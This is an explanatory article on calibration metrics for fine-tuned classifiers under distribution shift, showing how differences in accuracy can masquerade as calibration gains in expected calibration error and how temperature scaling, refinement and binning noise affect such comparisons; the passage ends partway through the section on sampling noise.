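# Separating accuracy gains from calibration gains when comparing fine-tuning methods under distribution shift

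## Background: fine-tuning, distribution shift and the claim of better calibration

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing neural network on labelled data for a particular task. The existing network, called the pretrained model, has usually learned from a large general collection of text or images, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) already encode patterns that many tasks share. To build a classifier, a team adds a small output layer, called the head, with one output per class, and continues training on labelled examples. RoBERTa, a language model common in this literature, learned by filling in masked words in running text. CLIP, an image model, learned to match pictures with captions. It can also classify pictures without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot use, by comparing each picture with a text description of every class.

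Fine-tuned models are often used on data that differ from their training data. In-domain (ID) data come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning examples. Out-of-domain (OOD) data involve the same task but come from a different distribution, and their labels are not used in training or in any later adjustment.

Natural language inference has a standard pair of ID and OOD datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,000 sentence pairs whose first sentences are photograph captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced MNLI, which draws on ten genres of written and spoken American English. *The RepEval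 2017 Shared Task* (2017) contrasts that range with SNLI's "relatively homogeneous captions". Annotators of both corpora worked from very similar instructions, and *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) infers from this that the three labels mean the same thing in each. Moving from SNLI to MNLI therefore changes the text but not the task. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023), RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI correctly classified 91.9% of SNLI test items and 79.9% of MNLI items.

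The usual starting point for images is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. Its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings" (*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021). ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains 30,000 images of the kinds those instructions excluded, such as cartoons, embroideries, origami figures and toys, covering 200 of the same classes. In *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023), Oh, Lim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.5% but lowered its ImageNet-R accuracy from 77.7% to 70.1%.

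### The methods under comparison

Losses of this kind prompted robust fine-tuning, a family of methods meant to preserve a pretrained model's performance on OOD data. The usual explanation for the losses is that ordinary fine-tuning overwrites useful pretrained features, and most of these methods limit how far the model can move from its starting point.

- Full fine-tuning, the baseline, trains every weight of the pretrained network together with the head.
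- Adapters are small extra modules that sit after each sub-layer of the network. Training changes only these modules and the head, and the original weights stay frozen.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also freezes the original weights. It learns a correction to the network's attention matrices, and builds that correction from thin matrices with few parameters.
- Prefix tuning leaves the network alone and learns extra vectors that go in front of the keys and values in each attention layer.
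- Weight decay towards the pretrained weights adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the training loss, where w is the current weight vector and w₀ the pretrained one. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero; this version pulls them back to where they began.
- Mixout swaps randomly chosen weights for their pretrained values at each training step, with a fixed probability.
- Linear probing before full fine-tuning (LP-FT) trains only the head at first, on top of a frozen network, and then trains everything. The aim is to spare the pretrained features from the large early updates that an untrained head causes. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy on ID and 68.9% on OOD data, ahead of both full fine-tuning and linear probing alone.
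- Contrastive fine-tuning (FLYP, for "finetune like you pretrain") applies to CLIP and similar models. It adds no head. It turns class names into captions and continues CLIP's original training, in which the model must match each image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch.

Adapters and related methods were designed to save parameters, while Mixout and regularization towards the pretrained weights were designed to improve accuracy and stability. Later papers looked for better calibration and reported it as a side benefit.

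### Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

For each input a classifier with K classes produces K numbers, its logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of predictions at that confidence that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The paper defines perfect calibration as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for all p between 0 and 1.

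A finite test set does not allow a direct check of that condition, because few predictions share exactly the same confidence. Researchers usually sort predictions into confidence bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A perfectly calibrated model's bars reach the diagonal, and bars below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions fall into each bin, so a bar far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of them.

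Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number and weights each bin by its size. With n predictions in M bins of equal width, where B_m is the set of predictions in bin m,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is the mean confidence. Researchers choose the number of bins, M. Guo and colleagues use 15, and He and colleagues use 10.

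Two bins and ten invented predictions are enough to see the arithmetic.

| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.41, 0.44, 0.46, 0.49 | 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 4 of 6 | 0.667 | 0.850 | 0.183 |

The lower bin holds 40% of the predictions and contributes 0.4 × 0.050 = 0.02 to the ECE. The upper bin contributes 0.6 × 0.183 = 0.11, so the ECE is 0.13, or 13 on the percentage scale that many papers use.

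The signed gap is a simpler measure, defined as mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole dataset, and a positive value means overconfidence. For the ten predictions it is 0.69 − 0.60 = 0.09. This is smaller than the ECE because the lower bin is underconfident, which cancels part of the upper bin's overconfidence (0.11 − 0.02). ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. So if a model is overconfident in every bin, which is the typical complaint under distribution shift, its ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy.

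A model with a low ECE can also have useless confidence scores. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes a dataset of seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is zero because its accuracy is 70%, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so a user can't tell which three to doubt. The model lacks refinement, which is the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the overall confidence level.

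### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration is a matter of overall level, and one parameter can correct it. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a positive number T. This preserves their order, so it changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy. For example, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the model's confidence in the first class is 0.84 at T = 1, 0.63 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5, but the first class ranks highest in all three cases.

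To find T, practitioners take labelled data that the model did not train on and minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(T) for the true class and penalises confident mistakes heavily. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) calls temperature scaling the most popular method for calibrating classifiers. It shows that the problem is convex in 1/T and has a single solution as long as the calibration set contains at least one error. If the set contains no errors, which is a risk when it is small, the best temperature goes to zero and the model becomes certain of every prediction.

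Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.5 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes. However, their setup assumes that the calibration data and the test data come from the same distribution. A shift breaks that assumption, and only experiments can show whether a temperature still works on the new data.

In-domain recalibration fits a separate temperature for each method on held-out ID data and applies it unchanged to OOD data. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model can do this. An oracle temperature is instead fitted on labelled OOD data, which a deployed system would not have, so it is useful only for analysis.

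### Four readings of one claim

He and colleagues report that methods which preserve pretrained features are "generally more calibrated than full fine-tuning", especially out of domain. Part of their argument is that RoBERTa is fairly well calibrated at predicting masked words before fine-tuning. With 15% of words masked, its ECE was 3.0 points on SNLI text and 2.7 on MNLI text. Fine-tuning on a paraphrase task then raised its average confidence to nearly 100% on encyclopedia text that was not an example of the task. Preserving the pretrained features ought to limit this overconfidence. This is a reasonable motive for the experiments but weak evidence by itself, because predicting a missing word and classifying a pair of sentences are different problems with different outputs.

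The general claim, "method X is better calibrated under shift than full fine-tuning", can mean at least four things:

1. Lower ECE as trained. X has the lower ECE on OOD data, with probabilities exactly as they come out of training.
2. Lower ECE after in-domain recalibration. X still has the lower ECE once each method has its own temperature from held-out ID data.
3. Lower ECE after an oracle temperature. X still has the lower ECE when each method gets the best temperature for the OOD data themselves.
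4. Lower ECE at equal accuracy. X has a lower ECE than a fully fine-tuned model that gets the same share of OOD answers right.

He and colleagues report "out-of-the-box" calibration, meaning that they tested their models as trained, without temperature scaling. On MNLI, LoRA had an ECE of 1.7 points against 4.1 for full fine-tuning. That comparison is the right one for someone who will deploy the model without adjusting its probabilities. It is weaker evidence about LoRA's merits as a training method, because a temperature takes a fraction of a second to fit and might give the fully fine-tuned model the same improvement.

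In experiments by Oh and colleagues, in-domain recalibration removed part of the calibration gap between full fine-tuning of CLIP and LP-FT. Before recalibration, full fine-tuning had an ECE of 11.6 points on ImageNet-R and LP-FT had 6.1. After a temperature was fitted for each method on ImageNet data (to minimise ECE, rather than the more usual cross-entropy), both had 4.8. Averaged over five shifted test sets, recalibration reduced LP-FT's lead from 7.2 points to 2.8. On these figures, part of LP-FT's advantage came from a difference in overall confidence that can be corrected using only in-domain labels.

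Oracle temperatures help locate the source of a calibration difference that remains after in-domain (ID) recalibration. If two methods tie under their oracle temperatures, the difference comes from how well each method's ID temperature suits the OOD data. If they still differ, the difference cannot be due to a single rescaling of the logits.

Temperature scaling does not change a model's accuracy. The LoRA model with the lower ECE on MNLI was also less accurate, at 77.5% against 79.9%. ECE changes with accuracy even when a model's confidence stays the same, so a raw comparison of these two models mixes differences in accuracy and calibration. Matching the models on accuracy removes the first difference, and an analyst can do this with or without recalibration.

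Controls sometimes produce a ranking reversal, in which the method that looks better calibrated in the raw comparison looks worse after the control. Oh and colleagues propose CaRot, which extends contrastive fine-tuning and trains the model partly on the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes, CaRot had an ECE of 3.7 points as trained and LP-FT had 8.9. After in-domain recalibration, CaRot had 5.3 and LP-FT had 5.1. A 0.2-point difference in a table without error bars is too small to rank LP-FT ahead, but CaRot's five-point lead is gone.

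## How calibration error moves when only accuracy changes

A model's ECE can fall because it gets more answers right, even if its confidence scores don't change. While the model is overconfident at every confidence level, each percentage point of accuracy it gains this way lowers its ECE by one percentage point.

### A lower limit on ECE

Write c_i for the confidence of prediction i, and let r_i be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The size of a bin times its mean confidence is the sum of the c_i in it, and the size of a bin times its accuracy is the number of correct answers in it. The bin size therefore cancels out of the usual formula, which leaves an equivalent form given in *Beyond ECE* (2026):

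$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in B_m}(c_i - r_i)\Bigr|$$

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Moving the absolute value outside the sum over bins can therefore only make the result smaller or leave it the same:

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-r_i)\Bigr| \;=\; \bigl|\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}\bigr|$$

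The right-hand side is the absolute value of the signed gap. The two sides are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. A bin whose confidence matches its accuracy adds zero, so it does not affect the equality.

ECE exceeds the absolute gap when some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. Let O be the total contribution of the overconfident bins to ECE and U that of the underconfident bins. Then ECE is O + U and the signed gap is O − U, so ECE exceeds the absolute gap by twice the smaller of O and U. In the earlier example with ten predictions, O was 0.11 and U was 0.02, so the gap was 0.09 and ECE was 0.09 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.13.

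The limit does not depend on binning. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) proves it for the ideal ECE, which compares confidence with accuracy at every exact confidence value. The theorem states that ECE is at least the absolute value of o × (share wrong) − u × (share right), where o is the mean confidence on wrong answers and u is the mean shortfall from full confidence on right answers. The first product is the part of mean confidence that comes from wrong answers, and the second is accuracy minus the part that comes from right answers, so their difference is mean confidence minus accuracy.

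For a model that is overconfident in every bin, then,

$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, derive the same identity and check how often its condition holds. They sorted the predictions of image networks into 100 bins and found that accuracy did not exceed confidence in 80 bins for ImageNet, 95 for CIFAR-100, 94 for STL-10 and 86 for CUB-200. The condition is therefore a good approximation for such networks but not strictly true. The counts don't measure how many predictions fall in the remaining bins, whose weight, U, determines the error in the identity.

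### What one more point of accuracy does

When every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. If a model gains one point of accuracy while its mean confidence stays the same and every bin remains overconfident, its ECE drops by one point. When every bin is underconfident, ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence, so the same gain raises ECE by one point.

Underconfidence is less common, but it does occur. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) tests a 421-million-parameter language model that answers multiple-choice and yes/no questions about workflows such as invoices and security alerts. Its accuracy, measured as agreement with labels from another language model, was 76.7%, and its mean confidence was only about 55%, a signed gap of −21.4 points. Accuracy exceeded confidence in every occupied bin, so every version of binned ECE came out at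 21.4, whatever the number of bins and however they were drawn. If a retrained version reached 80% accuracy with the same mean confidence, its ECE would rise to about 24.7. The remedy also depends on the direction of the gap. The model shipped with temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98, which lower confidence, but Nandakishore fitted a temperature of 0.47, which raises it.

Fine-tuned image models can also be underconfident. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) used temperature scaling to recalibrate a widely used vision transformer on ImageNet. The model had an accuracy of 85.1% and an ECE of 9.4 points, and the scaling raised its confidence.

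If every prediction has the same confidence q, and accuracy is a, ECE is |a − q|. As accuracy rises from below q, ECE falls until a equals q and then rises again. With q at 82%, models with 76% and 88% accuracy both have an ECE of 6 points. A difference in accuracy can therefore distort an ECE comparison in either direction, and the sign of a − q is needed to know which.

### Two ways to reach the same ECE

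Consider three invented fine-tuning methods, tested on the same OOD data and overconfident in every bin.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Change in confidence from A | Change in accuracy from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 82 | 12 | – | – |
| B | 76 | 82 | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| C | 70 | 76 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

B and C both halve A's ECE. Out of 1,000 questions, B answers 60 more correctly than A with the same average confidence, while C answers as many correctly as A with lower average confidence. Reporting only ECE would make them look like equally good improvements in calibration.

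Applying the identity to two models and subtracting splits any difference in ECE into two parts:

$$\Delta\text{ECE} = \Delta\text{mean confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}$$

For B this is 0 − 6 = −6, and for C it is −6 − 0 = −6. The split holds only if both models are overconfident in every bin. If both are underconfident in every bin, the signs flip. In mixed cases there is an extra term equal to twice the change in U.

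LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning on MNLI (an ECE of 1.7 points against 4.1, at 77.5% accuracy against 79.9%) reflects differences in both accuracy and confidence. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidences were 79.2% and 84.0%. LoRA's confidence was then 4.8 points lower, and its lower accuracy offset half of that, leaving the reported 2.4-point lead in ECE. On this reading LoRA resembles C. The assumption is less safe for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, because with an ECE as small as 1.7 a few underconfident bins would matter. Even without the assumption, LoRA's mean confidence cannot have been above 79.2%.

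A single model can be compared across datasets in the same way. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) trained a question-answering system on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, and tested it on three other question sets. The last column below is accuracy plus ECE. This sum is the highest mean confidence the system could have had, and it equals the actual mean confidence if every bin was overconfident.

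| Test data | Accuracy | ECE before recalibration | Mean confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (ID) | 32.9 | 27.1 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 25.4 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 24.9 | 41.0 | 65.9 |
| SQuAD | 12.4 | 41.7 | 54.1 |

HotpotQA and SQuAD have nearly the same ECE, about 14 points above the in-domain value. If the assumption holds, accuracy on SQuAD fell by 20.5 points and confidence fell by only 5.9, while on HotpotQA accuracy fell by 8.0 points and confidence rose by 5.9. An engineer would want to know whether confidence fell too little, as on SQuAD, or rose when it should have fallen, as on HotpotQA.

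Most models are more confident when they are right, so turning wrong answers into right ones normally raises mean confidence a little. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds fixed the mean confidence on right answers, μ₁, and the mean confidence on wrong answers, μ₀, rather than the overall mean. It shows that when every bin is overconfident, a one-point gain in accuracy lowers ECE by 1 − μ₁ + μ₀ points. Suppose A's confidence averages 85% on its right answers and 75% on its wrong ones, which gives the 82% mean confidence in the table. Its ECE then falls by 0.9 points for each point of accuracy. At 76% accuracy, its mean confidence would be 82.6% and its ECE 6.6, slightly more than B's 6. The closer μ₁ and μ₀ are, the closer the rate is to one point of ECE per point of accuracy.

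Si and colleagues varied accuracy without retraining by resampling their system's predictions so that 10%, 50% or 90% were correct. Before recalibration, ECE fell as accuracy rose.

Yang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in large language models. They compared eight pairs of models or settings, such as a 7-billion- and a 72-billion-parameter model from one family, on five question sets. Across the 40 comparisons, differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The correlation doesn't show how much of the lower ECE follows arithmetically from higher accuracy, because the more accurate model might also have better confidence estimates. Fine-tuning methods also usually differ much less in accuracy than these models did. But a gap of two or three points in accuracy can still account for two or three points of ECE, which is as large as many of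 the leads that fine-tuning papers report.

### Zero calibration error from a constant

The model that always answers "cat" has an ECE of zero because its constant confidence q equals its accuracy a, which makes |a − q| zero. Any classifier, however good, can get the same result by keeping its answers and replacing all its confidence scores with one number, its accuracy.

Chidambaram and Ge tried this on their vision transformer, using a procedure they call mean replacement recalibration. It measures accuracy on 10,000 held-out ImageNet images, uses that accuracy as the confidence of every prediction on the other 40,000, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. All figures below are multiplied by 100.

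| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Log loss is the cross-entropy that temperature scaling minimises. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), summed over classes and averaged over images. Lower is better for both. Judged only by ECE and accuracy, mean replacement easily beats temperature scaling, but its log loss is more than twice as high. Almost all of that loss comes from the 15% of images it gets wrong, where the true class receives a probability of about 0.15/999 and each image contributes about 8.8 units.

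Ordinary recalibration can approach mean replacement, which nobody would deploy. Si and colleagues fitted a temperature to their question-answering system by minimising ECE on in-domain data. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 41.0 to 12.5, but every prediction ended up with a confidence between 0.1 and 0.5, and right and wrong answers fell in the same bins. A user who wanted to know which answers to trust would have learned mainly that the system was often wrong.

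Under distribution shift, a model is less likely to get a low ECE by using its in-domain accuracy as a constant confidence. If the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa used its SNLI accuracy of 91.9% as its confidence for every MNLI prediction, its ECE there would be 12.0 points, about three times the ECE of its actual scores. A low OOD ECE is therefore somewhat better evidence than a low ID ECE, but a method could still achieve one by lowering all confidences by an amount that happens to suit the test set.

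### Calibration error and refinement error

Log loss and the Brier score expose mean replacement because each contains a second term that ECE lacks. The decomposition is easiest to see for the question of whether an answer is right. Let a(c) be the share of correct answers among predictions with confidence c. The average squared error in that group is a(c)(1 − c)² + (1 − a(c))c². Expanding the squares and collecting terms gives

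$$(c-a(c))^2 + a(c)\,(1-a(c))$$

Averaging over all predictions gives the Brier score for right and wrong answers:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\text{mean of }(c-a(c))^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of }a(c)(1-a(c))}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The calibration error is zero when confidence equals accuracy at every confidence level. Unlike ECE, it squares the gaps between them instead of taking absolute values. The refinement error is small when groups of predictions with similar confidence have accuracies near 0 or 1, because you can then nearly tell from a prediction's confidence whether it is right. It is largest for a group with 50% accuracy.

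Log loss splits in the same way. For a group with confidence c and accuracy a, it equals

$$\underbrace{a\log\frac{a}{c}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-c}}_{\text{calibration error}}\;+\;\underbrace{\bigl[-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

For log loss, the calibration error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the stated probabilities to the observed ones, and the refinement error is the entropy of the observed ones. Chidambaram and Ge prove a general version of this decomposition for Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes log loss and the Brier score. Their version conditions on all of the model's class probabilities, and they call the refinement error the sharpness gap. The squared version of ECE is the calibration error of the Brier score, but they show that the usual version, which uses absolute values, is not the calibration error of any loss in the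 family.

The three invented methods illustrate the two terms. Suppose each method gives all its answers the same confidence. A fourth method, C2, has the same accuracy and mean confidence as C but uses two confidence levels. Half its answers have confidence 0.96, and 90% of those are right. The other half have confidence 0.56, and 50% of those are right.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score | Log loss |
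|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.2100 | 0.2244 | 0.653 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.1824 | 0.1860 | 0.562 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.2100 | 0.2136 | 0.620 |
| C2 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.1700 | 0.1736 | 0.530 |

C and C2 have the same accuracy, mean confidence and ECE, but with C2 a user can have a person check the less confident half of the answers, and 90% of the rest will be correct. This isn't possible with C. Only the refinement error shows this difference, which is why C2 has the lowest Brier score even though B answers more questions correctly.

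Singh and colleagues found that methods which lower confidence across the board can make refinement worse. They studied calibration methods that add a penalty during training, including label smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the training labels. They show that its penalty is smallest when a model spreads its probability evenly over the classes, so it pushes down the top confidence on every prediction, right or wrong. In one of their examples, label smoothing cut ECE from 4.80 to 3.93 points, but AUROC fell from 90% to 78%. AUROC, a common measure of refinement, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Most of the methods they tested showed the same trade-off under natural distribution shift. Robust fine-tuning usually constrains a network's weights and not its output probabilities, so the finding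 may not apply to it. It is still a good reason to check whether a method that behaves like C has worse refinement along with its lower ECE.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy. As Yang and colleagues point out, with constant confidence q and accuracy a it equals q² + a(1 − 2q), so for any q above 0.5 it falls linearly as accuracy rises. At q = 0.82 each point of accuracy lowers the score by 0.0064, and B's six extra points account for all of its 0.0384 lead over A. Part of that lead (0.0108) appears as lower calibration error and the rest as lower refinement error, even though A and B have the same confidence on every question.

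*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 180 image classifiers and found that Brier score and log loss were highly correlated with classification error. To compare models on differences that accuracy doesn't explain, the paper fitted a straight line predicting each score from classification error and looked at how far each model lay above or below it. If a more accurate method has a better Brier score, its predictions are better overall, but the improvement may come entirely from accuracy.

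### Reporting calibration beside predictive quality

Chidambaram and Ge recommend that papers choose a loss that measures the overall quality of the predictions, then report both that loss and its corresponding calibration error. They support this mainly by comparing mean replacement with temperature scaling. They add that many influential papers, including two early studies of language models, report mostly or only accuracy and ECE. They argue that the reported numbers were not enough to distinguish a real improvement from an empty one, though they do not dispute the papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

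Chidambaram and Ge also warn against computing the Brier score only on whether each answer is right or wrong, as in the table of invented methods. Consider a classifier with 1,000 classes that is always wrong and always gives its answer a confidence of 0.002. Its squared error on the question "is this answer right?" is 0.000004, which looks excellent. Its full Brier score, over all classes, is about 1, because the true class gets almost no probability. The right-or-wrong version is misleading as a single summary of quality, but it is harmless when accuracy is reported next to it, because readers can see that the accuracy is zero. It also makes calibration easier to separate from refinement, because a normal test set is large enough to condition on one confidence number but not on 1,000 probabilities at once. Chidambaram and Ge use the full loss for overall quality and the confidence-only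 version for calibration error, and prove that the confidence-only calibration error is never larger than the full one.

This advice solves only part of the problem for fine-tuning under shift. Reporting a loss beside the ECE would show whether a method like C had flattened its confidence scores, but it would not distinguish B from a method that had improved its confidence estimates, because B's loss is lower too.

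### Does accuracy belong in calibration?

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so a model that keeps its confidence while its accuracy falls is miscalibrated. This is the failure people fear under distribution shift. One argument against treating accuracy as a confounder is that adjusting for it would discard the failure that the measurement was supposed to catch.

This is correct as a statement about the model, since B is better calibrated than A on these data. Someone who takes B's 82% at face value is off by 6 points, compared with 12 for A. Yang and colleagues argue for controlling accuracy, but they accept that ECE and the Brier score are meaningful summaries of a single fixed model on a fixed set of predictions. The raw numbers are the right ones to use when choosing which of two finished models to deploy without further adjustment.

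Papers on robust fine-tuning tend to make claims about the method, for example that preserving pretrained features improves calibration. B's method did not improve its confidence estimates here, because its confidence did not change. Its ECE is lower only because its accuracy is higher. The paper will already report that accuracy gain in another column, so listing both as separate benefits counts one improvement twice.

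The two answers also lead to different predictions. Suppose all three methods get 60% accuracy on a new dataset and their confidences stay the same. B loses its advantage over A, since both now have an ECE of 22 points, while C's is 16. On an easier dataset where each gets 85% right, A and B are off by 3 points and C, now underconfident, is off by 9. B and C had the same ECE on the original data, so that figure alone could not have predicted either result. The remedies also differ. A temperature above 1 could lower A's confidence as C's training did, but no temperature can give A the extra correct answers that B gets.

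A more empirical version of the objection starts from the finding of Minderer and colleagues that accuracy and calibration are strongly correlated across image models on OOD data. They conclude that optimising for accuracy may also benefit calibration. If so, controlling for accuracy would hide a real route to better calibration. Their conclusion is sensible advice for someone building a model, and B is an instance of it. It does not show that a more accurate model has learned to judge its own answers better, because the arithmetic alone would produce such a correlation among overconfident models with similar mean confidence. Nor does the arithmetic always win. On ordinary ImageNet images, larger models within most families were more accurate and still had *higher* ECE after temperature scaling. (Sampling noise in ECE also varies with accuracy, which complicates these comparisons further.)

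Minderer and colleagues also asked whether a practitioner should prefer a more accurate model or a better calibrated one. They compared two image networks in a setting where the user can decline to use an uncertain prediction for a fixed penalty. One network's classification error was 8 points lower, and the other's ECE was 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network incurred a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%, and they found the same result in the other model families they tested. This is unsurprising given how unequal the gaps were, but it suggests that B's kind of improvement is often more valuable than C's. Separating the two clarifies what the evidence shows about a method, but doesn't determine which method to use.

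Another response is to replace ECE with a measure that doesn't change when only accuracy changes. Si and colleagues propose MacroCE, which averages the mean shortfall from full confidence on right answers and the mean confidence on wrong answers. In the notation above it is ½(1 − μ₁ + μ₀), half the rate at which ECE falls as accuracy rises. It stayed nearly constant when they resampled their predictions to 10%, 50% and 90% accuracy. Temperature scaling also looked much less effective under MacroCE than under ECE. On Natural Questions, scaling cut ECE from 27.1 to 4.0 points but MacroCE only from 43.6 to 42.5. On SQuAD, ECE fell from 41.7 to 12.4 while MacroCE rose from 39.5 to 39.7.

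MacroCE is useful for testing whether a method has learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It does not measure calibration, though, because any model with constant confidence has a MacroCE of 50 points, whether that confidence equals its accuracy or exceeds it by 40 points. Yang and colleagues instead use ECE, and reweight the more accurate model's predictions until its accuracy matches the other model's.

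## Binning, sample size and the noise in calibration error

After matching two methods on accuracy, an analyst still has to compare their ECEs, which are estimates from a limited number of test examples. Each estimate depends on the choice of bins and the number of predictions in each. Part of the estimation error varies with accuracy, so it can make one method look better calibrated when neither is.

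### Two kinds of bins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same length, so with 15 bins, each covers about 6.7 percentage points. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so their edges are close together where a model makes most of its predictions.

The choice of binning matters because neural networks tend to be very confident. Pavlovic notes that the last few equal-width bins then often receive all the weight. If every confidence is above 14/15 (about 0.933), ECE with 15 equal-width bins has only one occupied bin and equals the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

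A wide bin can hide calibration errors in opposite directions. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 100 predictions with confidence 0.82, of which 92 are correct, and 100 with confidence 0.88, of which 78 are correct. Each group is off by 10 points, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data the binned error is never larger than the true error. It also shows that for any set of bins there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ImageNet experiment recalibrated a network with 64.3% accuracy and measured the error on 25,000 images. The error was about 2 points with 15 equal-mass bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Sampling noise also raises an uncorrected estimate as bins get finer,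 so an increase does not by itself prove that wide bins were hiding miscalibration.

### The noise floor

Consider a perfectly calibrated bin of n predictions, each with probability p of being correct. The observed accuracy will rarely equal p exactly. It has mean p and standard deviation σ = √(p(1−p)/n), and for moderately large n it is close to normally distributed. The mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is σ√(2/π), so the expected gap is

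$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{acc}-p| \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \;\approx\; 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A bin's noise floor is the average calibration error it would show if it were perfectly calibrated. With 5,000 test examples in 15 equal-mass bins, each bin has about 333 examples. Its noise floor is then 2.2 percentage points if its true accuracy p is 0.5, and 1.0 point if p is 0.95. The table gives the noise floor of the overall ECE, in percentage points, for 15 equal-mass bins that all have the same p.

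| Test examples | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 30,000 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

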